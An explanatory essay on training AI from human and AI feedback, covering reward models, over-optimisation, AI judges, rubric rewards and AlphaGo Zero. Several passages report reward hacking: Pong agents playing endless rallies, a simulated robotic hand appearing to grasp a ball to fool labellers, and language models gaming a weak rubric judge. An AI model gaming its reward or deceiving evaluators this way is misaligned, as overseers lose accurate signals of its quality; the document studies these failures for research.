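Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the agent acts, and ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts its policy to increase the reward that a reward model predicts. In the second, a program shows a person pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and the person picks the better clip, calls a tie, or says they can't tell. In the third, the reward model trains on these answers, which changes the rewards the agent learns from.

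The reward model gives a number to each step, and a clip's score $S$ is the sum over its steps. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that works much like chess ratings, turns two scores into the probability that a person will prefer clip A to clip B:

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{S_A}}{e^{S_A}+e^{S_B}}$$

Suppose clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1. The predicted probability that the person prefers A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73. Training tries to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the person's actual choice. If the person picks A, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31, and the scores change little. If the person picks B, the loss is −ln 0.27 = 1.31, and training lowers the scores of steps like those in A and raises the scores of steps like those in B. The comparisons don't show which step made a clip better, but the reward model can learn this from many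 of them.

People also sometimes press the wrong key, even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random. For two clips scored 6 points apart, this assumption cuts the loss from a wrong answer from 6.0 to 3.0, so a single mistake has less effect on the learned reward.

### What a few hundred judgments could teach

| Task | Comparisons | Who judged | Result |
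|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated-robot tasks | 700 each | Contractors for six, a researcher for two | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Contractors | Substantial learning in most games, but never past the first level of Qbert |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | The researchers | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Moving forward on one leg | 800 | The researchers | Learned |
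| Keeping level with other cars in a driving game | About 1,300 | The researchers | Level for much of the time |

The contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, so each task in the first two rows needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. The backflip needed less than an hour.

People saw less than 1% of the agent's experience. In the Atari games, 5,500 comparisons of two 25-step clips come to 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the 50 million steps in a training run. Saunders and colleagues' overseers, by contrast, had to watch every frame because one missed action could be catastrophic. A reward model can learn from a small sample because it applies what people said about one clip to similar situations they never saw.

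Christiano and colleagues also replaced the person with a program that knew the true score and always picked the better clip. In Atari, 5,500 human comparisons often worked about as well as roughly 3,300 from the program. But in one robot task people did better than the program, apparently because the instructions asked them to prefer a robot standing upright. In the driving game, people rewarded any progress towards passing a car, which helped the agent more than the game's own score did. These results come from single runs on each task, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

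The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for one Atari run cost about $25. They concluded that there was little to gain from reducing the number of comparisons further. That conclusion depends on how quickly a person can judge. Anyone can compare two-second clips of Pong, but comparing two long answers to a medical question takes more time and a more expensive judge.

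### The same number of comparisons, gathered too early

Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons throughout training, but more often at the start. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the clips came from an untrained agent moving at random. The rate of comparisons then fell to half its initial level by 2 million steps and to a quarter by 6 million. This gave the agent a usable reward early on and still let people judge its later behaviour.

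To test whether the timing of the comparisons mattered, the researchers gathered them all at the start. The number stayed about the same, at 700 for the robot tasks and around 5,000 for Atari, but the agents did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and they played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves.

The reward model had learned only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong agent constantly misses the ball, so early clips probably show many ways to lose a point and few ways to win one. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that nobody has judged. An endless rally avoids everything the reward model has learned to penalise, so the agent gains nothing by ending it.

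The perfect program supplied the answers in this test, so human error can't explain the failure. The number of comparisons can't explain it either, so the same amount of feedback can produce a good player or a very strange one, depending on whether some of it arrives after the agent's behaviour has changed. The researchers didn't compare a constant rate of questions with their declining one, so the experiment supports continuing to ask but not any particular schedule.

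### Over-optimisation

The Pong rallies are an example of *over-optimisation*. A reward model only approximates what people want, and an agent that trains against it for long enough will find behaviour that the model scores too highly. From then on, the predicted reward keeps rising while the true quality falls.

Measuring this with people would take a huge number of judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model. They used it to label comparisons between a language model's answers, then trained smaller reward models on those labels. Finally, they trained the language model against a small reward model and scored its answers with the gold model.

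The gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted it well:

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The constant $\alpha$ describes the early gain, and $\beta$ describes how quickly over-optimisation reduces it.

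With invented values of $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the gold score is 1.4 at a distance of 2, peaks at 2.2 at a distance of 7.4, returns to zero at a distance of 20, and is negative beyond that. Whatever the constants, the gold score loses its whole gain at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. A developer who sees only the small reward model's score gets no warning of this decline, because that score is still rising.

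More comparisons led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once didn't help, but using four times as many comparisons helped substantially. A designer can get more from a small set of expert actions by reusing it, as the drone researchers did, but a reward model seems to need new comparisons.

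The threshold of 2,000 is specific to this experiment, not a general minimum. The simulated robots learned from 700 comparisons, probably because their true rewards were simple functions of position and speed. Learning to judge answers to every kind of written instruction is much harder.

Gao and colleagues also tried penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point. In their tests this had the same effect as stopping early. It kept the language model from going too far past the peak but didn't raise the peak. They warn that the result may depend on their training settings.

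### Fresh rounds or one fixed set

The obvious remedy is to do what the Pong experiment left out and collect new comparisons of the agent's latest behaviour. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula predicts if $k$ reward models each cover an equal part of the distance. The final score rises by

$$\beta\,d\,\log k$$

In the invented example, four rounds would add 3.1 to the peak score of 2.2. The calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, which presumably requires as many new comparisons each time as in the first round. The predicted gain therefore comes both from collecting comparisons later in training and from collecting more of them, and the formula doesn't show how much each contributes. Gao and colleagues also expect the formula to fail if the rounds become too short.

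In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on a small language model, with about 1,000 comparisons per round. A reward model with 7 billion parameters made the comparisons in place of people. In the first round, the true score fell below zero when training moved the policy too far, but by the fourth it stayed above zero even when the policy moved a long way.

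One of their tests comes close to isolating the effect of timing. They trained the fourth reward model on only the latest 1,000 comparisons, so it had no more data than the first, and it still gave clearly better results. Using all 4,000 comparisons worked better still, which suggests that both the number of comparisons and when they are collected matter. Their main experiments don't include a test with 4,000 comparisons gathered at once from the starting policy, which would show how much of the result from using all 4,000 comes from quantity alone.

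The gains levelled off after three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after four. The most reliable approach was to reset the language model to its original state each round and retrain it with the improved reward model. When the researchers instead continued from the previous round's policy, a badly over-optimised policy seldom recovered, so correcting the reward model with new feedback may not undo what the policy has already learned from the old one.

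A larger experiment kept the number of comparisons equal and varied the timing. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a 9-billion-parameter language model in several ways. One gathered every comparison from the starting model. Another retrained after every 25,600 comparisons, and a third updated both the reward model and the language model after every 64. The two methods that gathered fresh comparisons during training outperformed the one that didn't. Earlier versions of the 64-comparison method improved for a while and then collapsed. Adding a small positive constant to each training signal prevented this.

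Asghari and colleagues' best method updated after every 64 comparisons and also chose which answers to compare. In their tests, it needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match what the fixed set achieved with 200,000. They also project that a million comparisons would achieve as much as a billion from a fixed set, but this is a guess because it extends the fixed-set curve to 5,000 times as many comparisons as they tested.

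The tenfold figure comes from an experiment in which the judge was a reward model, built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The same reward model scored the finished language models. The experiment therefore shows that the method learns this judge's preferences quickly, but not whether it would save as much with real people.

Timing explains only part of the advantage of repeated rounds. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) agrees that most studies find repeated collection clearly better than a fixed set. Based on controlled experiments, it attributes a substantial part of the difference to having a separate reward model, which many fixed-set methods omit. A team that switches to fresh comparisons and adds a reward model at the same time could easily attribute the improvement to the wrong change.

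### Choosing which comparisons to request

Each answer takes human time, so it makes sense to ask only useful questions. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the answers and asked about the clips on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks, this did worse than choosing clips at random. They called the method a crude approximation and wrote that the system should ideally ask the question whose answer is most valuable, which is the problem Krueger and colleagues study.

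The Bradley–Terry model suggests which comparisons are useful. If $p$ is the predicted probability that a person prefers the first answer, the information in their choice is proportional to $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 when the two scores are equal, 0.20 when they differ by 1, and less than 0.01 when they differ by 5, so it is hardly worth paying someone to make a choice the model can already predict. But two answers can also have equal scores because they are nearly identical, and then we learn nothing from the choice. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) therefore selects pairs that have moderate differences in reward and together cover a wide range of content, and reports better results than other selection methods.

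Asghari and colleagues had the language model write 16 answers to each prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs. A hundred small networks each predicted which answer in a pair the judge would prefer, and the judge then compared the pair on which their predictions varied most. For a question about whether a comment was positive or negative, this method selected "positive" and "Neutral". The least useful pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." Choosing pairs this way gave better results than picking two of the 16 answers at random.

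*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no such benefit. The researchers trained four language models of up to 7 billion parameters on labels from AI judges, and compared random pairs of answers with pairs chosen by a measure of uncertainty. Choosing the pairs did not consistently increase how often the judge preferred the trained model's answers, and each cycle of choosing and training took about 20 times as long. The researchers suggest that a modern language model's answers are already varied and relevant enough for a random sample to work well.

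The two studies differ in ways that might account for this. Oh and colleagues used a training method without a separate reward model, and Asghari and colleagues say they could not get competitive results that way. The studies' rules also select different kinds of comparisons. Oh and colleagues picked the prompts on which the language model was most uncertain, then took the pairs of answers with the largest gap in estimated reward. If those estimates are roughly right, these are the comparisons whose outcomes are easiest to predict. Oh and colleagues tested only this rule, so their result is good evidence against it and weaker evidence against choosing comparisons in general.

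Choosing the pairs did help in one respect. When Gemma-2B, one of the four models, trained on random pairs, some runs badly damaged its general abilities, and its average score on standard tests fell by about 10 points. With chosen pairs, the score hardly changed. The effect was much smaller in the stronger models.

The experiment also shows that fresh feedback can't correct a judge who prefers the wrong things. New labels keep a reward up to date with the policy's behaviour, and all the comparisons in the experiment came from the current policy. But with a weak judge, the trained models could win more than 90% of comparisons while their accuracy on standard tests fell by over 10%.

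### Where more labels stop helping

Even with a good judge, each additional comparison is worth less than the one before. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a formula for the gain from $M$ comparisons when the policy may move a KL divergence of at most $K$ from its starting point. Leaving out constants, it is

$$\text{gain} \propto \sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}$$

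Comparisons help find the best of the answers they cover. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 10 random answers is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. Each tenfold increase in the number of answers adds less than the one before.

When the number of comparisons limits the gain, doubling the comparisons from 10,000 to 20,000 raises the gain by only about 4%. If a careful comparison takes a minute, the extra 10,000 take 167 hours of human time. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the gain by 41%. The formula also implies that once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, moving the policy further brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation, so a team with few comparisons should stop training sooner.

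Aouad and colleagues tested the formula on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and it fitted closely. It also held for reward models of several sizes and for noisy labels. However, the derivation assumes that the pairs are chosen without any knowledge of the answers' quality. It doesn't cover methods like Asghari and colleagues', which choose comparisons based on earlier ones, so the slow growth may be largely due to using fixed sets of comparisons.

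Extra labels can also bring no improvement. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), adding 12 million unchecked comparisons did not improve the initial reward model, but adding comparisons that had passed checks by people and language models kept improving it. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers made some of the comparisons that failed the checks useful, which suggests that many of the original labels were wrong.

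Careful labellers can be fooled too. Gao and colleagues cite a simulated robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't. More comparisons from the same camera angle would only have reinforced the mistake. The gold-model experiments can't reveal this kind of failure, because their labels count as the truth.

Experiments that use a single gold model in place of human labellers can't measure disagreement between people, because the model has only one set of preferences. If 70% of people prefer answer A and 30% prefer answer B, a hundred labels would measure this split with a typical error of about 5 percentage points, and ten thousand with an error of about half a point. Collecting more labels wouldn't remove the split. The Bradley–Terry model fits it with a score difference of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, the same as if everyone slightly preferred A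 and chose it 70% of the time. Training then favours A for everyone, including the people who prefer B.

Random noise, which Asghari and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues did include, is easier to handle because it averages out. There is little direct evidence on how much real disagreement worsens results. Christiano and colleagues list inconsistency between contractors, plain mistakes, and the contractors' uneven pace as possible reasons why human answers produced worse results than perfect ones in Atari, but they didn't separate the effects of the three.

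*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, argues that designers should choose whom to ask as well as what to ask, because labellers differ in reliability. This should reduce the number of labels needed when some labellers are more careful or better informed than others. But when two equally careful labellers want different things, the choice of whom to ask also determines whose preference the agent will learn.

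## Replacing some human judgments with AI judgments

Several of the experiments on comparisons used a language model as the judge because human judges would have cost too much. Developers also train real systems this way and call the method *AI feedback*. The rest of the training can stay the same, with a reward model that learns to predict the AI's judgments and a policy that trains against the reward model.

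*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) describes how a language model can compare two summaries. A program gives the model written instructions, the original text and the two summaries, numbered 1 and 2, and prompts it to pick the better one. The program then reads the probabilities the model assigns to "1" and "2" as its next word. If these are 0.6 and 0.2, the program rescales them to 0.75 and 0.25, so the label records a degree of confidence as well as a choice.

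The order in which the summaries are shown affects the AI judge's answer. When Lee and colleagues swapped them, the largest of their three judges picked the same position again in 18% of cases, and the smallest in 56%. So they got each judgment twice, once in each order, and averaged the results. A summary that scores 0.75 when shown first and 0.45 when shown second gets 0.6.

People still write the instructions or principles and label a test set to check the AI judge against. In some systems they also spot-check its labels or take over the hardest cases. In the summary test, the largest judge agreed with people's choices 78% of the time and the smallest 63%. Human labellers agree with one another on about 73–77% of such pairs, but this doesn't show that the largest judge is as good as a person, because the researchers tested it only on pairs where the human labeller had strongly preferred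 one summary, and those are probably easier than average.

### Constitutional AI

The AI company Anthropic was the first to divide judging between humans and AI on a large scale. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant to be helpful and harmless. People judged helpfulness, and a language model judged harmlessness using 16 written principles, which the researchers called a constitution.

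The first stage started from a model that human feedback had already made helpful, but not harmless. The researchers gave it prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. Four times per prompt, the model criticised its answer using a randomly chosen principle and then rewrote it. The researchers then trained a fresh model to imitate the rewritten answers and some ordinary helpful ones.

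In the second stage, this new model wrote two answers to each provoking prompt. Another language model received the pair and one of the principles as a multiple-choice question, and the probabilities it gave to the two options became the label. This produced 182,831 comparisons of harmlessness. The researchers added 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, trained one reward model on both sets, and used it for reinforcement learning. People therefore supplied about 43% of the comparisons but none of those about harmlessness.

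People also wrote 42,496 of the provoking prompts, 438 comparisons to test whether language models could recognise the better answer, and the worked examples that showed the models what to do.

Crowdworkers then talked to pairs of finished models and chose the better answer at each turn. At a given level of helpfulness, the models trained with AI labels for harm were less harmful than the models trained with human labels for both helpfulness and harm. They also explained why they objected to a request, while the older models often answered evasively.

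This result doesn't show that the AI recognised harm better than people did. The human labels came from an earlier project, whose instructions had probably led workers to reward evasive answers. For the new test, the researchers told workers to prefer an explanation over an evasion if both were harmless. They were therefore judging the human-trained models by a standard that the models' training labels didn't reflect. Those models also hadn't gone through the first stage of training.

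A practical advantage of written principles is that a developer can rewrite them in minutes, whereas training on old labels still rewards whatever the workers preferred at the time. When over-trained models became too harsh or added stock reassurances, such as telling someone who had asked about racial superiority that they were valued, Bai and colleagues rewrote the principles to discourage overreaction. This seemed to help, though the researchers judged the effect only by reading samples.

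### Human and AI labels compared directly

A year after *Constitutional AI*, Lee and colleagues isolated the effect of replacing human labels with AI ones, which that paper hadn't done. They trained the same small language model with each kind of label on three tasks, and people judged the results.

| Task and measure | Starting model | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: how often people preferred them to the starting model's | – | 73% | 71% |
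| Helpful dialogue: how often people preferred it to the starting model's | – | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: share of answers people rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

The differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant. In head-to-head comparisons, people preferred the model trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue. The AI labels did better on harmlessness.

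The researchers estimated that each AI label cost $0.06 and each human label $0.67. At those 2023 prices, labelling the 92,000 comparisons in the summary dataset would cost about $5,500 with AI and $62,000 with people. The estimate excludes the cost of training the human labellers and setting up the AI judge.

The reward models trained on AI labels predicted human choices less accurately than the one trained on human labels, with 74% accuracy on summaries compared with 79%. The finished policies were equally good, so a reward model's accuracy is an imperfect guide to the results of training with it.

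Adding AI labels to the full set of human labels did not improve summaries. The policy trained on both beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the policy trained on human labels alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues suggested that other ways of combining the two might still work, and later researchers tried choosing which comparisons people should label.

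Developers have also given AI judges more to do. The 2025 book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how AI feedback spread from labelling comparisons to evaluating finished models, and then to scoring answers against written criteria. A 2026 statistical review of the same title says that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue but inherits many of its problems. It says the two central questions are how closely the AI's choices match people's and how any bias in those choices affects training.

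### Sending people the labels that are probably wrong

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, start with AI labels for everything and use human time to correct them. The name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, labels every comparison in the dataset, and a reward model trains on those labels. For each pair, the researchers then calculate

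$$\Delta = r(\text{preferred answer}) - r(\text{rejected answer})$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and the label decides which answer counts as preferred. A large positive $\Delta$ means that the label fits the general pattern the reward model has learned. If $\Delta$ is near zero or negative, the pair is hard to judge or GPT-4o probably got it wrong.

Sorting the pairs from highest to lowest $\Delta$ gives a curve with a steep drop at each end. The method accepts the AI's labels above the first bend. If that bend is at $\Delta = 3$, the method reverses the labels of pairs below −3 without human review, because they contradict the pattern so strongly. People start labelling at −3, where the labels are doubtful but the right answer is less obvious.

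The researchers train a new reward model on the human labels and the more reliable AI labels, then repeat the process. By default, they work on a random quarter of the dataset and have people label 4% of that quarter per round, or 1% of the whole dataset. Six rounds on a dialogue dataset used about 9,700 human labels out of 161,000, and seven rounds on a summary dataset used about 6,500 out of 93,000. The final reward model then labelled the entire dataset.

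On held-out dialogue comparisons, agreement with the reference labels rose from 74.7% for GPT-4o to 89.6%. For summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. The researchers then trained a language model on each set of labels using direct preference optimisation. This method learns from the comparisons without a reward model or trial and error, so this step isn't reinforcement learning in the usual sense. The table shows how often another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, preferred each trained model to the starting model.

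| Labels used in training | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| All from GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus 6–7% human labels, chosen at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o plus 6–7% human labels, chosen by RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human, as first recorded | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| All human, after correction by a reward model | 55.7% | 60.2% |

With 4,000 test prompts per dataset, chance could move each figure by about a point. The RLTHF labels still did better than every alternative in both columns.

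The last two rows weaken the claim that 6–7% of the human labels is enough. The "human" labels came from existing datasets that contain many mistakes. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed the 25% of dialogue labels and 20% of summary labels that conflicted with its predictions. They treated the corrected set as the truth and used it to supply RLTHF's human labels. Each of those labels therefore depended on the full set of original labels, which a team starting without any human labels would not have. The researchers reply that people with far fewer cases to label would make fewer mistakes, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

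In a further test, a small number of human corrections, even on well-chosen cases, had almost no effect when uncorrected AI labels far outnumbered them. By default, the method counts each human label four times in training and leaves out many of the doubtful AI labels. After five rounds on the dialogue data, accuracy was 87.7% with these two measures, 75.8% without them, and 75.7% with no human labels at all.

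### Choosing whose judgments to ask for

RLTHF assumes that each comparison has one right answer. When people want different things, an AI judge may predict some people's preferences much better than others'. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) take this into account when deciding which people to ask. They build on Miranda and colleagues (2025), who also train on a mix of human labels for selected comparisons and AI labels for the rest.

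In the 2026 method, a small language model reads a profile of each person and predicts the probability $p$ that this person will prefer the first of two answers. Three stronger models make the same prediction, and $\mu$ is their average. The expected squared error of the small model's label is then

$$s = \mu(1-p)^2 + (1-\mu)p^2$$

If the small model outputs 0.9 and the stronger ones average 0.2, $s$ is 0.65. If they all output 0.5, $s$ is 0.25, and if they all output 0.9, $s$ is 0.09. A human label is therefore most useful where the small model is confident and the stronger ones disagree with it.

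The method then multiplies $s$ by two weights. One is fixed, for groups that matter most to the application. The other is larger for people whose preferences the labels currently represent badly, and it shrinks as their labels improve. In the researchers' main fairness setting, someone whose labels have an accuracy of 0.7 out of 1 gets about 2.5 times the weight of someone whose labels have an accuracy of 0.9.

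Ding and colleagues tested this on Roleplay, a benchmark of invented people with synthetic preferences. They used true labels for 20% of the comparisons and trained a language model on the mix of true and AI labels, again with direct preference optimisation. This closed 75–86% of the gap in predicting preferences between a model trained only on AI labels and one trained only on true labels. Their way of choosing which comparisons got true labels also did better than choosing at random or by the small model's uncertainty. No real person answered any questions, so the experiment can't show what happens when people answer carelessly or change their minds.

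### Criteria written by experts and applied by models

People can also write down what a good answer contains and leave the checking to a model. Such a list is called a *rubric*. In Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, each question has its own rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, and the basic reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

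Here $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. Essential points have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. If there is one criterion of each kind, an answer that meets all but the important one scores 2.2 / 2.9 = 0.76.

The researchers trained a model on about 3,500 medical questions from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, and tested it on 1,000 others. In the rubric versions below, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10.

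| What guided the judge during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the question | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| A rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Expert guidance seems to have helped both as criteria and as a reference answer. But GPT-4o-mini judged answers in training and also graded the final test, so the trained models may have learned what this particular judge accepts.

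In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, also at Scale AI, looked for this problem. They trained one language model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, then had three more capable models from different companies check the answers. The table shows how many of the criteria newly credited by the training judge were rejected by all three checking models.

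| Questions | With GPT-4o-mini | With GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak judge often accepted answers that met only half of a two-part requirement, or gave credit for a claim that wasn't in the answer. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes the same kind of error when GPT-4o-mini or the newer GPT-5.4-mini judged HealthBench answers. The training reward rose while independent judges found that the answers met fewer of the criteria.

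The rubrics themselves had a second problem, which a stronger judge didn't solve. Capable judges given the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but those without it preferred the answers from before training. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that rubrics which mostly reward the presence of information encourage a model to keep adding claims.

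*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal using physicians' criteria held out of training. Shortening the answers by 42% didn't help. Grouping related criteria, so that an answer earns credit only if it meets all of them, recovered a third of the loss. For example, an answer that recommends the right drug at a dangerous dose gets no credit when the drug and dose criteria are grouped, but gets partial credit when they are scored separately. Having the judge consider the whole list at once recovered nearly 40% of the loss. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes hiding a changing part of the rubric during training, so that the model has no fixed list to exploit.

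The problem may also be detectable without outside judges. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers while it could see the rubric, then measured how much less probable the same answers became without it. This gap shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In training with the weak judge, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the outside judges' scores, but the weak judge's scores kept rising until the end of training or close to it.

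### When all the judges make the same mistake

Both ways of choosing which examples people label rely on disagreement between models. If GPT-4o consistently mislabels a whole category of answers, the reward model in RLTHF learns the mistake, $\Delta$ is large, and people check almost none of those pairs. Xu and colleagues have people check some of the labels that look most reliable, but these make up fewer than 0.1% of the dataset, or at most 161 pairs in the dialogue data. A mistake affecting 1% of them would turn up once or twice and look like ordinary noise. Ding and colleagues' method would also miss a mistake that all the models share, because $s$ is only 0.09 when all the models give 0.9 and all are wrong.

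Language models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This was more common among models from the same developer and among more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable, and warns that this could undermine panels of AI judges.

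Suppose three judges are each wrong on 10% of comparisons. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong on 2.8%. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong on 10%, so the second and third judges don't improve accuracy, and their agreement makes the judgments look more reliable than they are.

The usual reply is to use judges from different developers, as Mahmoud and colleagues did. They report that each of their three judges matched human graders about as well as human graders matched one another. This offers some reassurance about the judges' average accuracy, but it doesn't show that their remaining mistakes are independent.

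A preference for certain styles is another concern, since a judge that favors long answers will train a model to write them. People favor long answers too. In the summary experiment by Lee and colleagues, the model trained on AI labels and the one trained on human labels both wrote longer summaries than the starting model. Correcting for length reduced each model's success rate with human raters by 12 points, to 59% for AI labels and 61% for human labels. Replacing the AI judge with a person wouldn't necessarily remove this bias.

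Independent human checks have been rare in the more recent work. People judged the finished models in *Constitutional AI* and in the comparison by Lee and colleagues, but the main results for RLTHF, Ding and colleagues' method, and the rubric experiments came from AI judges or synthetic preferences.

### Tasks that still gained from human labels

In the RLTHF experiment, human labels helped least with summaries, where training on all the original human labels scored only 0.2 points higher than training on GPT-4o's. For dialogue, the gain over GPT-4o's labels was 1.8 points with the original human labels and 6.5 points with the corrected ones, so label quality mattered more than whether a person had made the labels.

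Reward models for general use gained more. *Skywork-Reward-V2* attributes most of its improvement to fewer than 500,000 human-verified comparisons, a couple of per cent of the final dataset. Software curated the other tens of millions. Fewer than 20 trained people did the human work over nine months, spending between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each comparison, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 each. At least for the easy cases, that is much closer to the cost of an AI label than the 2023 estimate of $0.67 suggests.

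Human revision also led to generally stricter scoring in agent safety, where a model acts on a user's behalf and can do damage. *RUBAS* (2026) used 200 training examples to compare rubrics written by three language models with a human-revised version. Scores were broadly similar, but the revised rubric was generally stricter, mainly because people had tightened vague or overly permissive criteria. With this approach, people revise each rubric once instead of judging every answer.

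In a small experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), a model trained on about 320 prompts with expert-written criteria improved most in style, phrasing and format, but it still didn't meet some criteria about content and facts. Using the AI judge for the whole run cost about $12.

Training a model to write well may not require new labels from experts. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) trains a model to write criteria that separate existing expert prose from a language model's current attempts, then uses those criteria as the reward. It reports large gains on academic papers, fiction and Wikipedia sections, but acknowledges that the criteria may still be biased towards its own model and don't fully capture expert quality.

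Lee and colleagues found AI labels just as good as human labels for summaries and conversation. They still recommend treating the labels of carefully trained human experts as the gold standard in medicine, law and employment, where a biased judge could do serious harm.

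## Training without human examples: Go, Diplomacy and language-model reasoning

An AI judge still approximates what people would say. Some tasks need no judge, because a program can check success exactly. It can apply the rules of Go to determine who won, or compare the answer to a maths problem with an answer key. Each check takes very little computation, so an agent can make millions of attempts, and designers have tried leaving out human examples too. In Go, the agent trained without human examples became stronger than the one trained with them. In the board game Diplomacy, a similar agent beat top players in two-player games but did poorly in seven-player games. A language model trained without human-written solutions got good at maths, but its reasoning was hard to read.

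### Go: from human games to self-play

DeepMind's AlphaGo was the first program to defeat a world champion at Go. According to Quanta Magazine (2017), earlier versions learned by imitating 100,000 games by top amateurs, then improved by playing against themselves. In March 2016 one of these versions beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and learned only from games against itself, without imitating human players (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). Its neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for every move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program simulates 1,600 continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. The simulations favour moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions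 so far, or that the search has rarely tried. The share of simulations that go to each move becomes that move's new probability, and these new probabilities usually pick much stronger moves than the network alone.

Training then adjusts the network to make this loss small:

$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a$$

Here $z$ is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise, $v$ is the network's prediction of that result, $p_a$ is the probability the network gave to move $a$, and $\pi_a$ is the probability from the search. A further term keeps the network's weights small. Suppose the network gives an opening move a probability of 0.1, but the search spends 960 of its 1,600 simulations on it. The search probability is then 0.6, and training moves the network's probability from 0.1 towards 0.6. The next search uses this improved network and finds even better moves.

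The search therefore replaces a human demonstrator by supplying a better move than the network would have chosen. The agent also creates its own practice tasks, since its opponent is always about as strong as it is. A new network automatically takes over the self-play if it wins more than 55% of 400 games against the best one so far.

### What the Go matches show

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, it beat that version 100–0.

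This result is weaker evidence about the value of human examples than it looks, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. In a separate test on fixed training data, switching to the newer network type added over 600 Elo points, and merging two networks into one added around 600 more. A player 1,200 points ahead should win about 999 games in 1,000. If those gains carried over to the match, the network design alone could explain the score.

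Silver and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training a network of the same design to predict human moves. They tested both networks on professional games.

| Network | Professional moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% |
| AlphaGo Zero after 3 days | 49.0% |
| Larger AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | 51.3% |

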